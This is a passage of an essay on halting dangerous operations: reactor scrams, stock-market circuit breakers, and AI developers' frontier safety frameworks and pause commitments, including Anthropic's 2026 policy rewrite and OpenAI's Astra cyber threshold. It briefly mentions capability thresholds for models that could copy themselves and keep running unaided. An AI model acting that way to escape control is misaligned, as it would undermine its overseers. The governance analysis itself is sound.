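
The NRC also uses scram counts to judge plants, and the industry has long argued that this could make operators hesitate. The most detailed version of the complaint is a letter from INPO, which Taylor (1989) sent to the NRC's commissioners in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*. INPO had found that 37 of 61 recent NRC plant assessments mentioned scrams, often with a suggestion that the plant should have fewer. It feared that operators who saw every scram as a mark against them would hesitate over a necessary one, and that technicians might adjust instruments to make scrams less likely. For this reason, INPO itself did not publish figures for manual scrams.

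INPO compared the NRC's approach to pressing a pilot to fly. It quoted Jerome Lederer, a former NASA safety director, who blamed the deaths of many early airmail pilots on pressure from the post office, which had to prove to Congress that airmail was reliable. INPO's evidence from reactors was weaker. It reported that operators had been slow to scram reactors manually in several events since early 1988, and that the NRC had stressed scram trends at most of the plants involved, but it admitted that it could not attribute the delays directly to the NRC. The overlap also means little, because the NRC mentioned scrams in more than half of all the assessments INPO reviewed. Taylor, then the NRC's acting executive director for operations, wrote that NRC staff generally disagreed that they were misusing scram counts but would clarify their guidance.

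The earlier calculation shows how a count could have this effect. With 1 unit of blame for a false-alarm halt and 40 for a missed one, the employee's threshold was about 2.4%. If every manual scram, necessary or not, adds 2 units because it worsens the plant's record, her threshold rises to about 7%. Counting automatic scrams too removes part of the incentive to wait, since she gains nothing by waiting if the reactor is about to scram by itself. She still gains by waiting if she thinks the trouble may pass without any scram, which is when her judgement matters most.

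The argument returned in 2000, when the NRC introduced a new oversight system. One of its indicators counted unplanned scrams, both manual and automatic, per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's running. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to leave out manual scrams. A draft from the NRC's *Initiating Event Performance Indicator Task Force* (2000) accepted that the indicator could discourage an operator from scramming the reactor, because doing so might cross a performance threshold.

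The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000) shows that the commissioners kept manual scrams in the count but asked for a quick review. The chairman, Richard Meserve, pointed out that plant owners had helped to develop the indicators and had not expected this one to meaningfully deter operators. Even the owners now seemed to disagree about it. Commissioner Nils Diaz shared more of the industry's concern. He wanted the NRC to focus on what had led an operator to scram, and to make clear to plant owners that safety actions were their responsibility, "PIs [performance indicators] or no PIs".

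It makes sense to count both manual and automatic scrams because, if only automatic ones counted, a crew that saw one coming could shut the reactor down manually first and keep the scram off the plant's record. This would do no harm at the time, and might even be safer, but the NRC would miss the fault that made the scram necessary.

The industry's alternative was to count unplanned shutdowns, however the crew carried them out. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) defined these as shutdowns in response to abnormal conditions that took the reactor out of operation within 15 minutes. Volunteer plants tried the measure for six months and reported the same eight scrams under the old and new definitions. But when the NRC reviewed the 92 scrams of 2000, it found 13 that the new measure would probably have missed. It kept the old measure, concluding that the new one would not have removed the incentive to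 hesitate either.

The trial could not have settled whether counting scrams deters operators from scramming. The NRC still judged the volunteer plants by the old indicator, so their operators had no reason to behave differently, and eight scrams would have been too few to show a change even if they had. A better test would compare how quickly crews scram in identical simulator emergencies when they expect the scram to count and when they don't.

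Riti's *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (2026), written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, confirms that the main indicator still includes manual scrams. The industry is now asking the NRC to drop a separate indicator for scrams with complications, arguing that the main one already counts them. The paper also notes that the NRC follows up every unplanned scram with at least some inspection. Operators may therefore be questioned about a manual scram, but they can justify it by pointing to their duty to stop.

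### Davis-Besse and enforcement discretion

The NRC can order a shutdown itself, but like anyone else it has to weigh certain costs against uncertain dangers. In March 1987 it shut down both operating reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *You Might be Operating an Unsafe Reactor If…* notes that the order cited evidence going back more than a year. According to *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, by the Pennsylvania monitoring group EFMR, congressional auditors reported ten years later that the NRC's guidance on when to shut down a plant did not cover every situation.

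The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio fell into such a gap. In 2001 the NRC worried about cracks in the nozzles through which control-rod equipment enters a reactor vessel, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down, then dropped it when the company agreed to stop on 16 February.

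In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the coolant. The reactor did not restart until 2004. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the shutdown had been delayed largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of stopping early.

The damage had built up over years, so the extra weeks probably added little to it. The failure to find the leak was more serious. Davis-Besse's written limits allowed no leakage through the vessel wall, and a confirmed leak would have required a shutdown without negotiation. But confirming a leak required an inspection, which could be done only with the reactor stopped. A limit written in advance works only if somebody measures what it covers, and without an inspection the company could treat the absence of proof as a reason to keep running.

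The NRC can also choose not to enforce a limit that a plant has reached. If the time allowed for a repair is about to run out and the work is nearly finished, an owner can ask for a notice of enforcement discretion, which lets the reactor keep running temporarily. This resembles a spaceflight waiver, except that an outside regulator grants permission.

There is a respectable safety argument for such exceptions, because a rule that always required the fastest possible shutdown could increase the danger in some cases. A reactor still needs cooling after a scram, since radioactive decay continues to produce heat, and shutting it down puts extra demands on equipment that may already be faulty. The NRC's *Issue 59* describes an attempt to compare the risk of core damage from an immediate shutdown with the risk from staying at power while a safety system was out of service.

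Exceptions to licence limits are harder to defend when they become routine. In December 2012 the NRC issued an internal memo on how plants could depart from their licences when doing work that might drain the reactor vessel. Workers at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania then twice did such work without the required secondary containment, the outer structure that limits the escape of radioactive material. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories 147* calls this deliberate violation of the licence with the regulator's approval. Because the plant had followed the NRC's guidance, the complaint is about the NRC, which had relaxed a written limit by memo without changing the licence.

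### What makes the duty workable

Operators can fulfil a duty to stop only if they know when and how to stop. Applicants for a licence must pass written and practical examinations and make at least five significant changes to a reactor's power, either at the plant or on a simulator. After Three Mile Island, the NRC raised the overall pass mark for the written examination from 70% to 80% and told plants to use simulators more. Licensed operators now take a test every year. To keep their licence active, they must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter.

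Simulators let operators practise taking over when automatic equipment does not act, so they can make the decision many times and learn from mistakes before a real reactor depends on it. In a test described in the NRC's *Scenario Outline*, candidates at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska had to trigger a safety signal by hand after coolant pressure fell to 1,600 pounds per square inch and before it reached 1,350. The examiners classed this as a critical task.

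Stopping is also easier to justify because a shut-down reactor, with its rods in and cooling running, is in a state that its designers have analysed and its crew have rehearsed. Written procedures cover the next steps, so an operator who is unsure what is wrong can scram first and diagnose the fault afterwards. Stopping is much harder to justify in work where nobody knows whether the halted state is safer.

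Operators also have legal protection from retaliation, but financial pressure can still discourage them from shutting down a reactor. A plant loses sales while it is shut down. A utility that can recover its costs through the electricity prices set by state regulators has less to lose from an outage than one that earns money only when the reactor runs. In its 1989 letter, INPO cited a warning from John Ahearne, a former NRC commissioner, about regulators that reward plants for performance. Ahearne thought incentives were sound in general, but would not want to fly with an airline whose regulators rewarded it for keeping its aircraft in operation for more hours a day.

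## Automatic halts: stock-market circuit breakers

A stock-market circuit breaker suspends trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount. No one has to recognise when to stop, whereas a reactor operator with a duty to stop still does. The circuit breaker is a tripwire, a condition fixed in advance that requires a halt when it is met.

An automatic halt doesn't require anyone to have the courage to stop, and no one takes the blame for a false alarm, so the employee in the earlier example would have nothing to fear. People can also write the rule in advance, when no one is losing money.

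Another reason for automatic halts in markets is that stopping alone is risky. A trader who waits for better information while prices are falling may find that everyone else has already sold at a better price, even though all of them might gain if they all waited. An exchange that closed by itself would also risk losing business to its competitors. A rule that stops everyone at once removes these risks.

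### From the crash of 1987 to the present rule

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash, thought the resulting disorder had acted as a kind of halt. It recommended designing halts in advance instead of relying on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

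The exchanges adopted their first rule that year and have rewritten it several times since. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) is the main account of those changes. The exchanges produced it for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, with advisers from six investment and trading firms.

| Year approved | Falls that trigger a halt | Length of halt |
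|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (then about 12% and 19%) | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| 1996 | The same | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points (about 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | Up to 1 hour; 1 hour or more; rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

Two episodes led to most of the later changes. The first came on 27 October 1997, when the Dow fell 350 points by 2:36 p.m. and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow dropped another 200 points and the market closed for the day at 3:30. Share prices had risen so much that 350 points was now a fall of only 4.54%, which had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. SEC staff found little sign that buyers had disappeared and treated the halt as a false alarm. The exchanges then changed the triggers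 to much larger falls, measured in percentages.

The new triggers were too high to halt trading during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes, and some shares traded at one cent, before prices rebounded within minutes. The smallest market-wide halt required a 10% fall, and even a fall that large would not have triggered it after 2:30 p.m. The recovery began at about the time a separate automatic rule paused trading in S&P 500 futures, contracts on the index's future value, for five seconds. This timing suggests that very short halts can help, though the evidence comes from a single afternoon.

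The exchanges then settled on triggers between the 1997 and 1998 levels. They also replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, which covers 500 companies and represents the market better.

### One trading day under the rule

Suppose the S&P 500 closed yesterday at 6,000. Before trading starts, the data system that serves the exchanges publishes today's three levels: 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. After the market opens at 9:30 a.m., the system checks the index every second.

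At 11:02:10 the index falls to 5,580, down 7%, and trading in all American shares and share options stops. Traders can still send orders to many of the exchanges, which hold them in a queue. At 11:12:10 trading in S&P 500 futures resumes, which gives everyone an idea of where prices are heading. At 11:17:10 each share's home exchange starts an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price. Other exchanges can trade the share again once its home exchange reopens it.

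The index recovers to 5,700, then falls below 5,580 again at 1:30 p.m. Trading continues, because a 7% halt can happen only once a day. At 3:30 p.m. the index reaches 5,220, or 13% down, but trading continues because falls of 7% and 13% stop the market only before 3:25 p.m. A later halt would leave little of the session, which ends at 4 p.m. Only a fall to 4,800 could now stop trading, and that halt would last until the next day.

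If the index closes at 5,200, the next day's first halt would come at 4,836, a 7% drop. Because the halt levels reset every day, the market could fall 6% a day for three days, a total loss of about 17%, without triggering a halt.

### How a halt could calm a market

Greenwald and Stein, two members of the commission's staff, later developed the theoretical case for halting trading in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991). They argue that crashes can come from the way people place orders. An investor who sends a market order accepts whatever price is available when the order arrives, which in a crash may be far from the last price on the screen. A limit order sets a maximum price, but the investor must choose it without the information that everyone else's orders would provide.

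An investor who thinks a share is worth $90 would normally buy it at $85. In a crash, her market order might go through at $95, or her limit order at $85 might go through just after news that makes the share worth $70. She and others like her therefore stay out, and the selling pushes the price down further than the news justifies. A halt gives these buyers time to find out how many shares people are trying to sell and at what price they are likely to trade, so that they can return.

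*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) shows in a model that a well-calibrated halt can also prevent runs, in which traders sell only because they fear that selling will soon become harder. The paper proposes a forward-looking rule that is strictest when a needless run would do the most damage.

### The magnet effect

The main objection to circuit breakers is that people change their behaviour when they see a halt coming. Someone with many shares to sell would normally spread the sales over the day, because selling them all at once drives down the price. If trading might stop, it is safer to sell immediately. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows that a halt can therefore make prices more volatile. In this "magnet effect", people sell faster as the halt gets closer, which brings it closer still. Automatic reactor trips don't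 have this problem because cooling water does not react to an approaching trip point.

Subrahmanyam also considers a large market and a smaller one, where a halt would stop trading in both. Traders move to the smaller market before an expected halt, so prices there become more volatile while the large market looks calmer. The larger exchange could conclude that its rule was working if it looked only at its own prices.

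*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) finds a magnet effect even in a market with none of the flaws that Greenwald and Stein describe. The model has two groups of investors, optimists and pessimists, who disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. Without a halt, the share price is roughly the average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth.

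If the market closes, the optimists can't sell when bad news arrives and might be unable to repay their loans, so they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before the closure. Only the pessimists are left to buy, and they won't pay more than they think a share is worth. Say the optimists value it at $100 and have 80% of the wealth, while the pessimists value it at $90. The price would be about $98 in an open market but $90 at the moment of closure. Optimists who expect this sell early, which lowers the price and makes the closure more likely.

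The fall is larger when pessimists hold less of the wealth. If they held only 5%, the price would drop from $99.50 to $90. Based on the model, Chen and colleagues also warn that regulators who choose a trigger by studying years without a circuit breaker will underestimate how often the breaker will go off.

In the 2017 model, once trading stops it does not resume until the end of the day, so the model describes the American halt after a 20% fall better than it describes a 15-minute pause. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that a circuit breaker leaves investors worse off overall when they trade mostly to share risk, but can leave them better off when they mostly speculate irrationally.

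### Laboratory markets

Real crashes cannot show what would have happened without a halt, so several economists have built small laboratory markets. For *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (1999), Ackert, Church and Jayaraman ran nine markets, each with eight traders, mostly finance students at Georgia Tech. They traded certificates that paid uncertain dividends, in periods of up to three minutes, and kept a share of their profits. A large price movement could end trading for the rest of the period in three markets and pause it for 30 seconds in three others. The last three had no halts.

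The threat of closure sped up trading to about one trade every 23 seconds, compared with one every 32 seconds under either of the other arrangements. One student wrote afterwards that the "possibility of interruption made me aggressive". Nobody facing a 30-second halt reported hurrying, and some said the pause had given them time to think. But neither kind of halt brought prices closer to what the certificates were worth.

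*Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents* (2002), by the same economists, tested halts in a setting where they had a better chance of helping. In about half of the periods, two of the eight traders knew the dividend, and in the rest nobody did. Traders who wrongly believed that others knew the dividend could push the price away from its proper value, and a halt might have led them to realize their mistake. The halts did not have this effect, and in the later periods prices strayed furthest in the markets with temporary halts. The researchers suggest that traders may have used the pause to dwell on irrelevant information.

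The effect of a trading halt seems to depend on what people can learn during it. *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2018) tested this with 80 students in groups of four. Each student held an asset that would pay 20 points if the market turned out safe. They could sell early, but the first seller got only 8 points, and the next three got 6, 4 and 2. If the market turned out unsafe, anyone still holding the asset had to sell at those prices. A public signal every four seconds indicated whether the market was safe. In some sessions, trading froze for ten seconds if two people tried to sell within three seconds of each other.

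When each signal was right 67.5% of the time, the freeze raised the groups' earnings by 6.7 percentage points of the possible total. When signals were right only 53% of the time, it lowered earnings by 5.6 points, and the first sale came about three seconds earlier than without a freeze. That loss shrank to 2.4 points in the second half of the experiment and was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence is stronger for the benefit with good signals. This benefit supports Greenwald and Stein's argument, provided that useful information arrives during the halt.

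### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after severe falls in share prices the year before. A 5% drop in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% drop closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of the rule, the index reached both levels. It fell to the 7% level within seven minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. On 7 January the index reached both levels again, and the market closed half an hour after it opened. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

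The rule combined the features that the theory and the laboratory results suggest are harmful. Its triggers were low for such a volatile market, and the second one closed the market. The two triggers were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell immediately. The triggers in the American rule of 1997 were also close together, and investigators thought this might have added to the selling that October.

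*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices. Chinese shares might have fallen sharply that week anyway, but bad luck alone probably doesn't explain two closures in four days.

### The four American halts of March 2020

Before the pandemic, the American circuit breaker had stopped the market on only one day. The pandemic then triggered four halts in ten days, all at the 7% threshold.

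| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halt mechanism worked. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading each time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Its main evidence is that quoted prices became steadier after trading resumed, to about the same degree as on other turbulent days that spring. But prices often settle after a shock even without a halt, and the exchanges were reviewing their own rule.

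*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between cases with and without the event being studied. Prices were more volatile immediately after reopening, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, and people bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The halt seems to have brought buyers back, roughly as Greenwald and Stein would predict.

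The evidence on the magnet effect is less clear. The MWCB Working Group found no sign of it at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that prices kept falling after each 7% halt but never reached 13%, and that on 11 March the index fell 6.07% without reaching 7%. This argument is weak because the magnet effect concerns how people trade before a halt, and prices after one are poor evidence of that. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, so there was hardly any trading before them to examine.

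Chen and colleagues studied trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that volatility, trading volume and the tendency towards sharp falls all increased as the market approached a trigger, and that volatility rose faster as the market got closer to it. This pattern fits the researchers' model, but a market close to a 7% loss would probably be volatile under any rule. A modest magnet effect is plausible, but there is no good evidence that it caused any of the four halts.

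Chen told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without the halts, and that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as it approached the triggers. A critic quoted in IFLR's *PRIMER* sees no sense in stopping just after the opening auction, when the market has been closed all night and has only just set its prices. Measuring the fall from the morning's opening price would avoid this. The exchanges considered the problem of early halts but did not change the rule.

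### Repeated halts in South Korea

South Korea's recent experience raises the question of how often a circuit breaker should trigger. Its rule halts trading for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction, if the main index, the KOSPI, stays down more than 8% for over a minute. A 15% fall triggers the same halt and auction, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

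The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counted the halt on 26 June as the fifth of the year. There were at least eight by 29 July, when trading stopped for the second day running as investors sold shares in chipmakers. The 20-minute halts did not end the wider decline, nor are they meant to. Chen advises setting the trigger according to how much a market normally moves, and by that standard Korea's 8% trigger may have become too tight. 2026 may also simply have brought an unusual number of crashes.

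### When an automatic halt works

An automatic halt needs a trigger that is public and hard to dispute. The American trigger levels are public before trading starts, and the exchanges prefer to base them on an index because one large order could distort the price of a single product. But a price is only a proxy for whether the market is still functioning, which is what regulators care about. The 1997 trigger halted trading unnecessarily, and its replacement arguably failed to halt trading when it should have. Automatic halts still require a difficult judgement, which somebody has to make in advance when setting the threshold.

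Chen suggests that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. Ackert and colleagues summarise a related argument that Subrahmanyam made in 1995, that officials who can choose when to halt trading may do better than a rule because they can use more information. Both suggestions have merit, but they would again require someone to call the halt and answer for it.

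The stop should also be short. A 15-minute pause takes up about 4% of a trading day, and the S&P 500 fell by 7% or more during the day only 16 times between 1962 and the review in 2021, so false alarms take up little trading time. Short pauses also give traders less reason to rush than closures do, as the Georgia Tech students showed.

The American rule also sets the restart time in advance, so nobody has to prove the market is ready. This is reasonable when the stop is brief and resuming is not itself dangerous. But a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit should not restart just because a set time has passed. Even a timed restart needs practice, and the exchanges rehearse theirs four times a year. While preparing for a test in 2019, they discovered that they had different plans for opening on the morning after a 20% fall.

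Finally, nobody should gain by staying open while others halt, which is also why proposals to halt AI development often cover all developers at once. The American rule comes close to this by stopping shares and options together. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts of March 2020 had begun. CME, the main futures exchange, had no automatic link to the rule and stopped trading by hand when it heard of each halt on a conference call. Stopping took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

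## Deciding at the time: AI developers' case against binding pauses

Stock exchanges can halt trading by rule because everyone can see the level of a share index. Companies that build the most capable AI models have nothing so clear to measure, and some now argue that they should judge each case as it arises instead of promising to halt under set conditions, as they once did. From 2023 they published frontier safety frameworks, policies that fix in advance which model capabilities require which safeguards. If a model reached a capability threshold before the safeguards were ready, the developer was supposed to stop.

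### What the developers promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running unaided. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, hard for criminals to steal. Anthropic also committed to pause if its models advanced faster than its safety measures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

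OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises it as limiting development or deployment according to a model's level of risk. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, all three companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which included a promise to stop in extreme cases.

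| Document | Condition | Wording of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Its ability to scale up models outruns its safety procedures | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Safeguards cannot keep risks below the developer's thresholds | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A model reaches a warning threshold before safeguards are ready | "put on hold further deployment or development", or take other protective steps |
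| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches "Critical" capability before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "halt further development" |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A model in training matches one that needs security Anthropic does not yet have | "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all its close rivals have strong safeguards | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" |

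Anthropic's 2025 wording came closest to an operating procedure. If the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could first use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those were not enough, it would replace the released model with a weaker one or, if security was inadequate, delete the weights. It also promised to warn staff that training might pause and to rehearse a pause, much as reactor crews practise on simulators. The governance section of its 2026 policy no longer mentions rehearsals.

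The other two companies left themselves more discretion. OpenAI at first ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could release a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, found the new structure more sensible but objected that OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

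### The rewrites of 2026

Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The safeguards that would keep the risk of catastrophe low are now in the second category, and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

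Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This first duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, it must delay until its own are at least as good. Neither duty applies when Anthropic has a close rival with poor safeguards, which is the case the company worries about most.

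Anthropic spelled out in April 2026 that it can still choose to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July version now in force, adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic's leaders are therefore permitted to stop, but unlike reactor operators, they have no duty to do so.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its rulebook was out of date and began preparing a new version.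 It also paused its largest planned training run of one kind, among the first such pauses at any developer.

The basic design of OpenAI's framework was then nearly three years old. The threshold at least worked as an alarm, since OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra within a day of reaching it. But the company then started rewriting the rule just as it began to apply, so it is hard to tell how much the rule itself constrained anyone.

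### The case for judgement

Thresholds written years ahead are partly guesses. Anthropic admitted this in 2023, when it compared its scheme to building an aeroplane while flying it and warned that its ideas about the higher safety levels would probably look little like the final version. Its early models were essentially chat programs, while those of 2026 can run code and carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic had no threshold for AI that speeds up AI research until October 2024. Its 2023 policy did have a threshold for models that could copy themselves, but the company later made it only a prompt for further testing, because it decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. The original policy could therefore have stopped work needlessly over self-copying and failed to stop it over AI that speeds up research.

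Tests also rarely give a clear answer. In its explanation of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because a weapon takes more than knowledge. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

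The same thing happened with research automation. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds at the time, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". A reactor's technical limits, which rest on engineering analysis, are much firmer.

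A binding pause can also distort the assessment that triggers it. If declaring a threshold crossed would stop a company's training for years, its staff have a strong incentive to find that the model falls just short of the threshold, or that the safeguards are just good enough. The nuclear industry made a similar complaint about counting manual scrams. A company may describe a danger more honestly if acknowledging it doesn't automatically require the company to stop training. This argument is serious but hard to test from outside.

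Developers may also be unable to put some of the safeguards in place. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A developer that halts until it has that level of security may not know how to restart, whereas the owner of a reactor with a broken pump knows how to repair it and resume operation.

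### When a lone pause makes things worse

Anthropic's rewrite relies mainly on an argument about competition. If one developer stops to add safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

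Some invented figures show when this argument holds. Suppose a careful developer has a 60% chance of leading the field and a careless rival has 40%. The chance of catastrophe is 4% if the careful developer leads and 10% if the rival does, so the overall risk is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 10%, or 6.4%. Now suppose the careful developer could, by pausing, cut the chance of catastrophe under its lead from 4% to 1%.

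- If the pause reduces its chance of leading to 20%, the overall risk rises to 8.2%, and it should not have paused.
- If the pause reduces its chance of leading only to 50%, the overall risk falls to 5.5%.
- The pause breaks even if the developer keeps a 40% chance of leading.

The result also depends on how careless the rival is. If the rival's figure were 5% instead of 10%, even the pause that used up most of the lead would reduce the overall risk, from 4.4% to 4.2%. The example leaves out the possibility that a pause prompts others to stop or encourages them to speed up.

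Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest against long pauses in a close race with a much more reckless rival. It is weaker against a pause of days or weeks, which would probably reduce a lead only slightly. A company could have kept a binding rule for short halts while giving up its promise of an indefinite halt. The argument also depends on a developer judging fairly how careful its rivals are, which is difficult when judging them less careful would allow it to continue.

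### The replies

Critics of the rewrite answer that a rule does not bind if its author can change it when it becomes burdensome. Anthropic never hid that it could revise the policy, and earlier versions allowed for the possibility that rivals would not keep similar commitments. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose the changes, and the board approves them, so the people who can change the rule are the same people who would otherwise have to bear the consequences of a pause.

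The history of smaller changes gives the critics some support. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It explained, reasonably, that the short interval led to rushed tests. In May 2025, just as it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use and had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, it narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the dangers in question did not justify defending against such insiders. Each change may have been right, but both made the policy easier to comply with.

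Anthropic also knew the competitive argument when it made its promise. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, it warned of a "race to the bottom" and said that the danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours". In the 2026 policy, Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones press ahead, "has not yet arisen". By its own account, the politics had changed. It had hoped that governments would act by the time models reached the higher thresholds, but they had moved slowly.

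That is a real change in circumstances, and a developer would be foolish to ignore it. But commitments are worth most in circumstances like this. A promise to pause only when governments make everyone pause adds little to what the law would already require. OpenAI wrote its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet laws in California and the European Union, but those laws largely let developers choose their own thresholds.

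When test results are unclear, assigning the burden of proof is a better response than abandoning halts. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. This default halt worked at least once, in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards without having established that they were necessary. It later called the cost reasonable. The same rule would be far more burdensome if it required safeguards that nobody knows how to build, because an unnecessary halt could then last for years.

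In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments with this change, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had scaled back its safety commitments because of competition. Mowshowitz considers that account oversimplified but not wrong.

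### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. This was the first real test of the rewritten policy at its highest capability level.

The July 2026 policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first requires models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second, which the company relied on, requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

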